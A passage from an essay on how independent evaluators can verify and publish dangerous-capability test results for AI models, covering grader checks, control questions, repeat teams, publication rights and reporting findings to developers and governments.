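A third person is easier for both sides to accept. If the grader has misjudged ten answers out of 200, someone who reads 40 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them. But if only one question is broken, the chance of seeing it is 20%. Starting with the answers marked wrong would be better, because refusals and formatting errors end up there. These answers are also usually less hazardous, though some may be correct answers that the grader misjudged. The reader should also check a few answers marked correct, in case the grading is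 too generous.

Control questions take little effort and expose nobody to dangerous text. An evaluator could add easy, harmless questions and give the grader some prepared answers whose quality experts have already agreed on. It could also run a public model with a known score on the same test. If that model does much worse inside the enclave than outside, the set-up is probably at fault.

Repeating the test with the same software reduces random error but repeats any systematic fault. All three of Beam's runs would have contained the dollar-sign problem. A second team should therefore write its own test code. In describing a joint exercise with other institutes, UK AISI notes that small changes in method had strongly affected results in earlier rounds.

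The second team also needs the same version of the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added blocks to its programming interface. Two teams that tested the public service a few months apart could get different results even if neither made a mistake.

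For agent tests, software can help review transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a language model to rate each transcript from 0 to 3 for signs that a tool or service failed. An enclave could release only the number of runs with each rating. People would still need to check the software's ratings, including on transcripts it didn't flag, because checking only flagged transcripts would reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

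Controls require few enough resources to include in every test. When a low score would justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards, a third person should also read a sample. A second team is most useful when the score is close to the threshold or the first two checks disagree.

### Who may publish

A sound result does little for outsiders if the developer can suppress it. SecureBio therefore lets developers check its reports for confidential business information but does not let them remove poor results.

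SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material. It identifies this material using the list of topics that BioTIER expects models to refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and government. If it removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes corrections and, where publication is appropriate, releases its report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

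Releasing the two reports together gives readers both accounts at once, but it could let a developer delay the evaluator's report by delaying its own. The contract should set a deadline after which the evaluator may publish alone. It could also require the developer to give a reason for any objection to a passage by then, and have a neutral expert settle disputes. The developer's review of the report can be short after a double-blind test. The developer has less to protect because the evaluator has never seen the weights, and it can't judge whether a passage reveals test questions it hasn't read.

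Evaluators should also agree to publish something whatever the result. If they publish scores only for safe models, attackers can infer that a model without a score is dangerous. Reporting every result in the same format, with only a broad score and description, would reveal less. For a serious finding, evaluators could say publicly that the model crossed a threshold set in advance, without naming the tasks involved.

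### Who receives the full findings

If a test reveals a dangerous ability, some people need more detail than the public report gives. The developer's safety staff need to know which topics and which version of the model the result concerns, so that they can strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release. They don't need the exact questions. A government body with cleared biologists may need to read the model's answers to judge how serious the danger is, and could do so on a screen inside the enclave.

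Under the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, authorities receive a developer's technical documentation only after the EU's AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to whoever receives the documentation. This process suits routine oversight, but an authority can't request a finding it doesn't know exists.

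The two sides should therefore agree before the test on who will receive a report and what result would trigger one. The evaluator should be able to send the report without the developer's permission, since a developer close to a release has a reason to delay it. The government body should receive the report at the same time as the developer, so that it can ask about the company's plans before the model is released. If the weights are already public, nobody can withdraw the model, and the warning may be more useful to companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.
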